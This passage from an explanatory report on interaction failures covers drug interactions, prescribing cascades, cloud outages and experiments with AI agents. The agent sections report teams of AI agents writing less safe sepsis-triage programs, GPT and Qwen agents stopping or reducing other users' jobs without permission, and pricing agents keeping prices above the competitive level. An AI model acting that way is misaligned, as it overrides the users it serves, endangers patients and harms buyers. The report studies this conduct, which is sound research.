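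The 2010 list could bias the comparison in either direction. Guthrie and colleagues note that it includes interactions unknown in 1995, which makes that year look worse. But it may also leave out drugs that were no longer in use by 2010. Regulators withdrew one of these, the heartburn drug cisapride, in 2000 because it could dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm, especially when taken with certain other medicines.

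Newer figures are hard to add to the series. *Polypharmacy in primary care*, published in 2024, cites an NHS report that 15% of people in England were on five or more medicines in 2019, and a Spanish study that found 8.9% in 2015. Both figures are lower than the Scottish one for 2010, but the researchers counted differently, so they do not show a decline. The Scottish data give about 21% if one counts narrow classes of drug, but about 7% if one counts the broad chapters of the prescribing guide.

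### How much of the exposure becomes harm

Most potential interactions do no harm. Some patients stop one drug before they start the other, and others take a risky pair because their doctor thinks the benefit is worth it. *Polypharmacy, drug–drug interactions and adverse drug reactions in older Chinese cancer patients* (2025) found that the most common risky pair was aspirin and clopidogrel, which doctors often prescribe together to prevent clots, accepting a higher risk of bleeding. In 2013, 23.0% of the patients had a significant interaction and 8.1% had an adverse reaction of any kind. Even if interactions had caused all the reactions, only about a third of the patients with a significant interaction would have had a recorded reaction.

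Harm can also grow more slowly than exposure. Guthrie and colleagues cite American data from 1995 to 2005, when the share of outpatient visits by people on five or more medicines rose from 6% to 15%. Visits in which someone reported harm from a drug rose from 13.2 to 18.1 per 1,000 people, an increase of 37%. The counts of harm include harm from single drugs, and doctors miss or fail to report much of the harm that drugs cause.

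British hospital figures, however, give no sign that harm from drug reactions is falling. In 2004 Munir Pirmohamed and colleagues attributed 6.5% of admissions at two Merseyside hospitals to adverse drug reactions, and about one in six of these reactions to interactions. In 2022 some of the same researchers attributed 16.5% of medical admissions in Liverpool to drug reactions. The comparison is rough because the later study was much smaller and covered only medical patients.

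### Prescribing cascades

In a prescribing cascade, a drug causes a side effect, and a doctor mistakes it for a new illness and prescribes another drug, which may have side effects too. *Optimising drug treatment for elderly people* (Rochon and Gurwitz, 1997) describes several examples, including metoclopramide, a nausea drug that can cause the stiffness and tremor typical of Parkinson's disease. Older Americans who took it had three times the odds of starting a Parkinson's drug. The odds showed no clear increase at low doses but rose fivefold at the highest, which suggests that metoclopramide was the cause.

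The most studied prescribing cascade begins with a calcium channel blocker, a common drug for high blood pressure. The drug widens small arteries, which raises pressure in the tiny vessels beyond them and makes fluid leak into the ankles. A doctor who sees swollen ankles may suspect heart failure and prescribe a diuretic, which makes the kidneys remove salt and water. The diuretic does little to stop the leak and can cause dehydration, dizziness and falls.

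The chain can continue, because some diuretics raise uric acid in the blood. Rochon and Gurwitz report that patients on the usual doses were about twice as likely to start treatment for gout. Many people with gout take anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can raise blood pressure, the original problem. Researchers studied these links separately, so nobody knows how many patients experience all of them. *Research on prescribing cascades*, a 2023 review of 32 studies, found 49 different cascades involving between two and six drugs.

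In *Association of a calcium channel blocker and diuretic prescribing cascade*, Rochon, Austin and colleagues (2023) followed 39,347 older people in Ontario who had high blood pressure but no history of heart failure and had just started a calcium channel blocker. Within 90 days, 4.8% of them received a diuretic. Those who did had a 21% higher rate of emergency visits and hospital stays than similar patients who did not receive one, with a margin of error from 2% to 43%.

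Some of these patients would have needed a diuretic anyway. *Magnitude of and Characteristics Associated With the Treatment of Calcium Channel Blocker–Induced Lower-Extremity Edema* (2019) allowed for this by looking at which of the two drugs American patients started first. Patients started a diuretic 1.88 times as often in the 180 days after starting a calcium channel blocker as in the 180 days before. For other blood pressure drugs, the ratio was 1.12. If the ratio for calcium channel blockers would otherwise also have been 1.12, these drugs led to about 40% of the diuretics started in the 180 days after them.

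Doherty, Perry and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in patients' notes. In *Characterising prescribing cascades in older community-dwelling adults attending general practice*, they searched Dutch records for nine cascades that experts consider important and found 21 possible cases in 18 of 710 patients (2.5%). Among patients who started a calcium channel blocker, 9.2% received a diuretic within a year. But when a doctor and a pharmacist read the notes, they judged only 6 of the 21 cases to be real cascades and could not decide about three. Doherty and colleagues cite an earlier check of the calcium channel blocker cascade, which confirmed 35 of 64 cases.

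Prescription records therefore falsely indicate many prescribing cascades, and they also miss some real ones. *Appropriateness over Numbers*, a 2026 review, gives the example of a dementia drug that slows a patient's heart until the patient receives a pacemaker. The records don't show this cascade because the side effect was treated with a device rather than a second drug.

Growdon, Tjota and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making and Downstream Outcomes of the Gabapentinoid-Diuretic Prescribing Cascade*, looked at why doctors fail to recognise cascades. They read the notes of 120 American veterans who had started gabapentin or pregabalin, two related drugs for nerve pain, then developed swelling and received a diuretic. Both drugs are known to cause swelling, but doctors mentioned this possibility in only four cases. In 72 cases, one person had prescribed the painkiller and another the diuretic.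 This fits Merton's point about ignorance, since the person who saw the swelling had often not chosen the painkiller.

One man in his sixties took gabapentin for nerve damage from chemotherapy, and his legs swelled. A heart scan was normal. His doctors switched him to pregabalin, but the swelling grew worse, and a scan of his legs was also normal. They then gave him a diuretic. Within two days he became lightheaded and unsteady, and this lasted until he stopped taking it. Of the 120 patients, 28 had some possible harm from the diuretic within 60 days, and six of those went to an emergency department or hospital. The study included only suspected cascades, so these figures do not show how common cascades are among all patients who take the painkillers.

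### What warnings and reviews achieve

Software can instantly check a prescription against a list of dangerous pairs, but doctors override most of its warnings, many of which are irrelevant to the patient. In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues published a trial of a stronger warning that made it hard for doctors to order warfarin together with an antibiotic that increases its effect. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these warnings, compared with 14% of the time without them. The researchers ended the trial early because the warning had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

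A broader programme in Tayside worked better. Tobias Dreischulte, Guthrie and colleagues (2016) trained staff at 33 general practices, gave them software that flagged patients on risky combinations of painkillers and blood-thinning drugs, and paid them to review those patients. The share of at-risk patients with such prescriptions fell from 3.7% to 2.2%. Hospital admissions for stomach ulcers and bleeding fell by about a third, but there was no clear change in sudden kidney damage.

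Reviewing all of a patient's medicines has worked less well. In the OPERAM trial, published in 2021, doctors and pharmacists in four European countries used software to review the medicines of older hospital patients who took many drugs. Over the next year, 21.9% of these patients returned to hospital because of a drug problem, compared with 22.4% of patients who received ordinary care. The Tayside programme may have succeeded because it concentrated on a few combinations that doctors already knew to be dangerous and could easily change.

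### Software systems that work alone but fail together

A cloud service runs on many separate programs that store data, schedule work or allocate computers, and different teams usually maintain them. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) studied cross-system interaction failures, in which each system works as specified but the systems are built on different assumptions about what passes between them. The definition excludes cases where one system breaks and others that depend on it stop.

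In one Google outage, engineers had removed a monitor from the system that identifies users. The monitor then reported that the system was using no resources. A program that sets resource limits treated this zero as the real demand and cut the system's allowance, which disrupted Gmail, YouTube and other services.

Tang and colleagues read 55 public incident reports: 20 recent ones each from Google and Microsoft, and all 15 that Amazon had published in detail. They attributed 11 of the 55, or 20%, to interactions between systems. Those 11 outages lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, and eight also disrupted other services. With so few reports, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. Companies also tend to publish only their most serious incidents, so the share among all failures may be quite different.

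The researchers examined the causes of 120 such failures among seven widely used open-source programs. About half involved data, and most of these came from mismatched names, formats or labels. For example, the storage program HDFS gives compressed files a size of −1, but the analysis program Spark did not allow negative file sizes, so its jobs crashed. Another 32% involved settings or monitoring, and the remaining 17% involved how programs coordinate work and share resources.

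The paper also gives a figure of 37% for open-source software, based on 105 bug reports from 2011 to 2014 that were already labeled as possible cross-system problems. The figure is not a share of all failures, and it doesn't show whether interactions were becoming more common.

Seven programs form 21 possible pairs, and the 120 failures involved 14 of them. More than half occurred in just three pairs: Spark with Hive, Spark with YARN, and Flink with YARN. Testing is therefore more practical than it would be if the failures were spread evenly across all 21 pairs. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check whether components work together, included any of the other six programs. When Tang and colleagues tested Spark and Hive together, they found 15 new mismatches, nine of which the developers had acknowledged by the time the paper appeared.

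Connections between programs may still be multiplying faster than such tests. In *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, Xu and Sun (2024) argue that engineers now divide cloud services into smaller, simpler parts that interact in more complex and varied ways. Their argument is plausible, but nobody has counted interaction failures consistently over many years.

### Failures that outlast their cause

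Some interactions keep a system down after the original problem has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave the first general account of these events, which engineers had known under many names. The usual mechanism is a retry storm, in which programs that receive no answer to a request send it again. This is sensible if the first request got lost, but if the server is overloaded, the repeats add to the load.

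*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model of a server that can process 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones from users. Users resend any request that goes unanswered for four steps. If a brief surge leaves 100 requests waiting, each new request waits about three steps, so users resend nothing and the server clears the queue in 20 steps. If a longer surge pushes the queue well past 140, each new request waits more than four steps, and its sender resends it. At least 60 requests then arrive per step, so the queue grows by at least 25 per step even though demand has returned to normal.

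The server is working as hard as ever, but much of its work is answering repeats of requests it has already answered. In practice, users may also have given up by the time an answer comes. Brooker (2021), an engineer who writes about such systems, describes the result as "Up, but down." Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that each component's way of recovering would work on its own but keeps the others from recovering. In their model, engineers can prevent the failure by making senders wait longer before each repeat, or by making the server handle new requests before repeats.

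In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, although some reports were too vague for them to be sure. They added one from inside Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases, and the longest lasted over three days. In most cases engineers had to reduce the load, for example by turning requests away, before the system could recover. At least 4 of Amazon's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable. Tang and colleagues also used Amazon's published reports, and some outages may fit both definitions, so the two shares should not be added.

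An outage at Amazon on 19 and 20 October 2025 shows how long the effects can last. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the company ran three independent copies of a program that updates the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database, so that updates could continue if one copy failed. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, a slow copy put an old set of addresses into use just as a faster copy was deleting old sets. This left the database's main address empty, so other services could no longer find the database.

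Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but customers still could not start new virtual servers. While the database was out of reach, the program that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its registrations for many of them. It tried to renew so many at once that the attempts expired before they finished and went back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers had no prepared procedure for it. They limited new work and restarted machines, and by 5:28 a.m. the registrations were back. A backlog of network settings then caused further problems, and new servers did not work normally until 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after engineers had fixed the original fault.

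Engineers can reduce the risk by keeping more spare capacity, but this costs money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache, which keeps copies of popular answers, handles 90% of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second with the same database. If the cache then fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Operators often choose to run this way because it saves a great deal of money on ordinary days.

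*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes metastability as a rare cause of failure overall but a surprisingly common one in widely reported cloud outages. This supports the worst-case version of the claim better than the other versions. Engineers at Amazon are trying to predict such failures, but in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues say testing alone cannot find them because there are too many combinations of conditions to try.

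### Exposure, harm and checking

| | Medicine | Cloud software |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers count | People who receive a risky pair of drugs | Serious outages that an interaction caused or prolonged |
| Divided by | All adults in a region | Published incidents |
| Change over time | Doubled between 1995 and 2010 | Unknown |
| Harm in the cases counted | Usually none | Always some |

The Scottish data are the best direct evidence that interactions become more frequent as people combine more technologies. Both the number of people exposed and the rate per person roughly doubled in fifteen years. But these figures measure exposure, and harm also depends on how often an exposure injures someone. If exposure doubles, harm stays level only if the risk per exposure halves.

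Checking could achieve much of that, but perhaps not all. The Tayside programme reduced the risky prescriptions it targeted by about 40%. An equally effective programme for every dangerous pair of drugs would have reduced the doubling since 1995 to a rise of roughly a quarter, but it would have cost far more because it had many more combinations to cover.

Cloud software has no comparable measure of exposure. Nobody counts the mismatches that have not yet caused an outage, so the reports can show that interactions matter in serious failures, but not whether the risk from each connection is rising or falling. A company could add many connections and still have fewer outages if it tested them better.

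A family doctor can look up most of the drugs a patient takes and a list of pairs to avoid, and can usually stop a drug within days. No one has a list of all the technologies a town depends on, or of the combinations that are dangerous. In the veterans' records, doctors who had both kinds of information still missed a known side effect almost every time. Harmful combinations of a refrigerant, a farm chemical and a power system would probably be harder to notice. But most technologies never come together the way drugs do in one body, so the Scottish rates cannot be applied to society as a whole.

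Some regulators have begun to keep part of such a record. Since January 2025, the European Union has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors use these registers to identify suppliers that many firms depend on, which helps them find common causes of failure. But the registers don't list which technologies interact.

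## Experiments with people and AI agents in linked systems

Prescription records and outage reports rarely show what would have happened in the same system with fewer links. In an experiment, researchers can run the same task many times and change only the links, the number of participants or the way they divide the work. But an experiment can't show how often harmful interactions happen outside it, because the researchers decide how often problems start.

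### Dörner's simulated region and town

In the 1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner began putting people in charge of simulated communities. In a study he and Franz Reither published in 1978, twelve people governed Tanaland, an invented region in Africa. They could order almost anything, and most improved farming and medical care. The population then grew faster than the food supply, and famine often followed. Some players poisoned the rats and monkeys that ate the crops. Those animals had also eaten insects and been food for leopards, so insects multiplied and the leopards attacked cattle.

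In a larger study, 48 people each served as mayor of Lohhausen, a small simulated town, for ten simulated years. The program had more than 2,000 variables. Players learned, for example, that many young people had no work, the swimming pool needed new tiles and transport links were poor. They could ask any question and make any decision.

In *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (1983), a lecture on thinking and acting in complex situations, Dörner compared the best players with the worst. The worst worked like a repair service, dealing with the most obvious problem and dropping it as soon as a more obvious one appeared. Others became absorbed in details. In some of the games, players punished people for bad news, for instance by dismissing workers when a factory's output fell.

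The best players worked out what vague goals such as "better" transport meant, and kept roughly the same priorities from one session to the next. As the game went on, they asked fewer but more detailed questions. They also made supporting decisions for each main one, such as a plan to pay for new housing, and sometimes stopped to review their methods.

Dörner reported that neither intelligence nor education explained who did well. But when Matthias Stadler and colleagues pooled many studies in 2015, they found a moderate correlation of about 0.43 between intelligence and performance. The habits of good players may also be partly a result of success, because a mayor whose town is doing well has fewer crises to deal with and can more easily keep to a plan.

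One of these habits, self-reflection, has better support. *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* describes an experiment with a firefighting simulation in which some players had to answer three questions about what they understood and what they would do differently. These players did better than those who were not asked the questions or who spent a break on an unrelated task.

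Dörner's games show how people dealing with linked problems create chains of remedies, each meant to fix a side effect of the last. Every player who acted as mayor governed the same simulated town, so we can't tell from the games whether fewer links would have helped.

### Delays and information in the beer game

In the beer distribution game, four players each run one part of a supply chain: the retailer, the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory. Every week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player up the chain. New beer usually takes about four weeks to arrive. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not discuss their plans. Each week, a player pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case owed to a customer.

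In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games played by 44 students and executives. Customers bought four cases of beer a week at first and eight from week 5 onwards. Nothing else changed from outside, but the factory's orders rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week. Players typically ran out of beer and then ended up with far too much. Their costs were ten times what a simple ordering rule could have achieved with the same information. Typical players may do even worse, because Sterman had discarded 37 other games for bookkeeping errors, and these tended to have slightly larger swings.

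A short formula explained most of the variation in what players ordered:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × beer already on order)

Here a is the share of a shortage that the player tries to correct each week, and b is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The best value of b is 1, but the players' average was 0.34. Suppose a player is 30 cases short, sets a at 0.65, and receives nothing for three weeks. A player who counts all the beer on order will order about 29 cases beyond normal demand over that time. One who ignores it will order about 59, and most of the surplus will arrive after the shortage has ended.

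One factory manager in the study played almost exactly like this, with a at 0.65 and b at 0. The factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69 cases. In another team, the factory manager counted everything on order and corrected only about a third of any shortage each week, so that factory's orders swung less than the orders it received.

People can go through a failure and still learn the wrong lesson from it. When Sterman asked players after the game to draw what customers had bought, most drew a large rise followed by a fall. They blamed customers for swings the players themselves had caused. Many said they needed better forecasts, which would not have stopped them from ordering the same beer twice.

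In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) tested whether adding a link between players would help by comparing 11 teams under the usual limits with 11 whose members could all see one another's stock. Everyone knew that customers would buy between zero and eight cases a week, with each number equally likely. Orders became more variable from one player to the next in 27 of 33 comparisons without the shared figures and in 23 of 33 with them. The shared figures made the swings smaller overall, mainly for distributors and factories. But 42 of the 44 players who saw the figures still gave too little weight to beer on order, the mistake that caused the swings.

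AI agents can manage these delays better than people. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents in all four roles with more than 100 students. Qwen-3 4B, a small model, cut average costs by 77% without special help and by up to 80% with better instructions, shared data and spending limits. Older models without such help did about half as well as the students.

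Results differed greatly between identical games. With GPT-5 mini, the worst of 30 games cost more than twice the average. When Qwen-3 4B played the same game repeatedly, the retailer's orders hardly varied, but those of the distributor and factory varied widely. Each agent reacted to small differences in the orders it received and made them larger. Taking the most common of 100 answers for each order did not help, which suggests that the models lacked a sound ordering policy. These are small or older models, so the strongest current ones may be steadier.

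When Long and colleagues told every agent what customers were buying that week, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it helped one older model further, but more advanced models did worse than with the current figure alone. A fixed budget, which limited how much any agent could order, cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick by weakening the effect that one agent's panic ordering could have on the next. In another version of the game, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that agents pursuing their own interests did worse as a group, and that sharing information helped.

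### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that a team of AI agents may be less safe than a single agent based on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested five Claude models to find out why.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers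 ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

The team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 35 or 36 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 with Opus 4.1, and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, agents built a news recommender that could gain more views by promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A test of one agent, or of a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will do on another task.

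Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another AI model read the agents' logs and record whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. The next table compares each arrangement with the ordinary team across all five models, giving the increase in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after allowing for those three behaviours.

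| | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13, possibly by chance | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. This is a correlation, and the model that read the logs had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgment. The result for the safety lead is stronger evidence because the researchers chose which teams had one. The lead was a coding agent responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change anyone's work. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

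The lead and the specification were more reliable together than separately. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably help either, although all sailors on aircraft carriers have a similar duty.

Whether one agent had the duty and authority to check how the parts worked together mattered more than the number of links, which does not explain the gap. In the ordinary team, only the manager had a link to each of the eight coders. A group chat connects all 36 possible pairs of agents, and if anything it made the sepsis programs safer.

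The other tasks support this explanation less strongly. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. When agents wrote consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap, but most of the other models showed little or none. Srinivasan and colleagues also chose tasks on which earlier teams had done badly, so the average gap across ordinary work could be much smaller.

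### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams shared one goal, but agents that work for different people may have to compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios. The agents shared a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

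The next table gives results for two of these settings. For the budget, it shows the value of finished work as a share of the highest possible value. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who had to give up a place got a new one.

| | One agent for everyone | One per user, with messages | One per user, without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
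| Budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 70% | 81% |

Messages helped a great deal with the budget but made Opus 5 worse at the clinic. Agents there could already read shared notes about patients, so they had less need to message each other. With most other models, clinic teams did at least as well without messages.

Larger teams left more of the work undone. When four agents shared a budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents took some action. With sixteen agents, those shares fell to 10% and 25%. The larger teams also had different jobs, so the number of agents may not explain the whole drop.

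GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work in total than other runs of the same scenario. A measure of the group's success can therefore improve while some users lose out.

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not received it by the time it ordered. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with Opus 5 and blocked each order until the agent had read its messages. It then honoured 73% of the requests, compared with 46% when they reran the same cases without the block.

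Letting only a lead agent place the order raised the figure to just 47%. A lead had worked much better with the shared budget, where every version of the role the researchers tried improved the Claude teams' results. The budget agents needed someone to set priorities, while the booking agents needed to wait for a message. For the code queue, telling the agents which changes mattered most worked about as well as adding a lead.

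A single agent has an advantage in these comparisons because it receives everyone's requests. People with separate employers or private information often can't pool their requests this way. If everyone relied on one agent, a fault in it could also affect them all, and the scenarios did not measure that risk.

### Prices and shared servers

More participants can also reduce harm. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs were not told to cooperate and could not send messages, but they learned to keep prices high. With two sellers, they gained about 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over full competition. The share fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, so buyers did better when there were more sellers. Sara Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that pairs of agents based on GPT-4 also set prices above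 the competitive level.

Agents may also cause trouble by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received and accepted, all 16 chose A. The ten that A rejected then moved to B, and the eight that still had jobs returned to A. When agents could not see these figures, those rejected mostly tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

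The same figures were very useful when A failed and then recovered. The official status report ran two rounds late, but the figures showed that A had completed a job and so was working again. In one version of the test, agents based on Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74% of deadlines without the figures and 20% with them. A shared source of information can crowd one server on a normal day but prevent missed deadlines after an outage.

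In another test, Ezaki and colleagues gave the last nine agents proof that A had recovered. The group could finish eight jobs in the final round if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B, but only six jobs if all nine chose A. In four of the five models, nearly every agent chose A. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

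The researchers then gave the agents random numbers without saying what they were for. Groups of GPT-6.1 Sol agents finished 5.1 jobs on average when all nine agents received the same number, and 7.3 when each received a different one. The agents chose A about equally often in both cases, but they were less likely to crowd the same server when their numbers differed. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite groups improved similarly, while Haiku agents kept choosing A whatever number they received.

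Spare capacity removed the loss. Haiku groups finished every job when six jobs remained instead of nine, or when agents had two rounds instead of one, even though every agent still chose A. Real services with spare capacity could have the same weakness for years without any sign of it until demand rose.

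## AI in use: software flaws, hurried repairs and agent incidents

Outside the laboratory, AI's best-documented contribution to linked failures is indirect. AI models find security flaws in software much faster than people do. Attackers can use the same models, so the software's owners hurry to install patches (updates that repair flaws), and some of these patches break the systems they were meant to protect. In November 2026, American bankers and officials blamed this chain of events for some of a series of outages. AI agents have also caused harm directly, by doing things their owners did not expect.

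### From faster discovery to broken systems

Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, gives a record of about 1,400 for October, about eight times the roughly 170 fixed a year earlier. The November multiple is larger only because Microsoft fixed so few flaws in November 2025, about 60. For the two months together, the increase was about elevenfold.

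Across all software, researchers and companies had disclosed 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, up from roughly 48,000 in the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,363 that attackers had used, or about one in 73. Owners could not safely have ignored the rest, because nobody knew beforehand which flaws attackers would choose, and some attacks go unnoticed. Prompt patching also removes flaws before anyone can use them, which makes the warning look unnecessary afterwards, as in Merton's self-defeating predictions.

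Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a company that tests security by attacking it, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without the usual testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Publishing a patch adds to the hurry, because attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch.

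Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini (2026) in *'A failure of implementation'* that the problem is missing knowledge. An AI model finds a flaw in seconds but may not identify what else the fix will break, and the person who approves the patch sees the recommendation but not the systems it affects. The American veterans' doctors had a similar difficulty when one had prescribed the painkiller and another was treating the swelling.

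Haste is only part of the explanation, because a company that installs many more patches could have many more outages without becoming more careless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company installs 100 patches a month and 2% of them cause trouble, which makes two bad patches. If it installs 1,000 with the same care, it will have 20. If shorter tests also raise the share to 5%, it will have 50.

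### The emergency repair of PHP

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, so a single serious flaw in it could cause failures at a very large number of sites. On 21 October 2026 PHP's maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models.

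Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left open, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) had no reports of mass attacks.

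The repair was fairly successful, at least in its first days. Its main side effect was that some sites were harder to reach for a while, by their owners' choice. The two flaws were faults in one program, not an interaction. Like CrowdStrike's faulty file, they mattered because so many computers shared them.

### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), a blog post by an engineer who studies software failures, lists nine prominent outages in six days. *Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) lists one fewer. Nobody has reported that an attack caused any of the nine. The next table covers the six with at least some public account of the cause.

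| | Stated cause | Evidence that security patching was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Defect in a July update, exposed by heavy load | None |
| Air traffic control, 13 November | Problems installing a router | None |
| United Airlines, 16 November | A technical issue | None |
| JPMorgan Chase and other banks, 16 November | A software bug, according to JPMorgan | Private accounts to Congress, later a public statement by Bank of America's chief executive |
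| National Security Agency, 17 November | No official explanation | Private accounts to Congress |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | None beyond the word "update" |

The other three were at the AI company Anthropic, the hotel group Marriott, and Workday, which sells software for managing staff. No report had linked any of the three to patching when Hochstein made the list on 18 November.

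Microsoft's outage is the best documented. People's computers and phones connect to its email service through gateway servers. In July Microsoft changed the software on these servers to fix an earlier problem. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that the company released the change gradually over several weeks, and that it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Gradual release, the remedy CrowdStrike adopted after its own failure in 2024, did not prevent the outage because the defect appeared only under heavy load on newer servers with many processor cores. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that Microsoft had tested the change on less powerful machines.

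On 12 November three ordinary conditions coincided: nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, an automatic switch had moved Teams chat traffic onto the same gateway about 15 hours earlier, and American demand reached its daily peak. Servers began to freeze. The traffic management system sent their users to the remaining servers, which froze in turn, and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding. Barriers meant to keep the failure within one region did not work.

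The engineers took about three hours to work out that the load was high because servers were missing, not because more people were using the service. When they restarted servers, the waiting traffic froze those servers again, so this was also a metastable failure of the kind Bronson and colleagues described. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

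The final version of Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) concludes that the three conditions would have done no harm without the defect. The defect had also done no harm for months without them, so the incident was a true interaction, followed by a cascade. The July change was a repair that backfired, but it was not hurried. Microsoft denied that its AI had played any part.

Microsoft also revised one of the causes in its final report. It had first blamed the missing capacity on an unrelated issue the day before, but later attributed it to planned maintenance. Anyone who classified the outage from the early version would have recorded two coinciding faults instead of one fault and routine maintenance.

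Less is known about the others. The ground stop followed work to replace old copper lines, and neither L3Harris nor the FAA has mentioned a security patch. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, says that United's pilots lost several applications for 30 minutes, affecting fewer than 150 flights. ABC News' *1.5-hour-long system outage forces United Airlines to delay departing flights* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 90 minutes. Apple blamed an internal update, according to CBS News' *Apple says some services remain disrupted after outages caused by internal update* (2026). That update may or may not have included security repairs.

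The bank outages are harder to count because customers do not always know whose system has failed. Someone who cannot send money to a friend at Chase may well blame their own bank. Semblen's comparison of news coverage, *Online outages reported at major US banks*, lists complaints from customers of Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank and the payment service Zelle. JPMorgan, which owns Chase, blamed "a temporary issue related to a software bug in on-premise hardware systems". According to Tangermann's *Wait, Why Did Every Major Bank Just Go Down?* (2026), Chase told the Associated Press that some transactions were slow but that customers could still reach their money.

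### What bankers and officials said about patching

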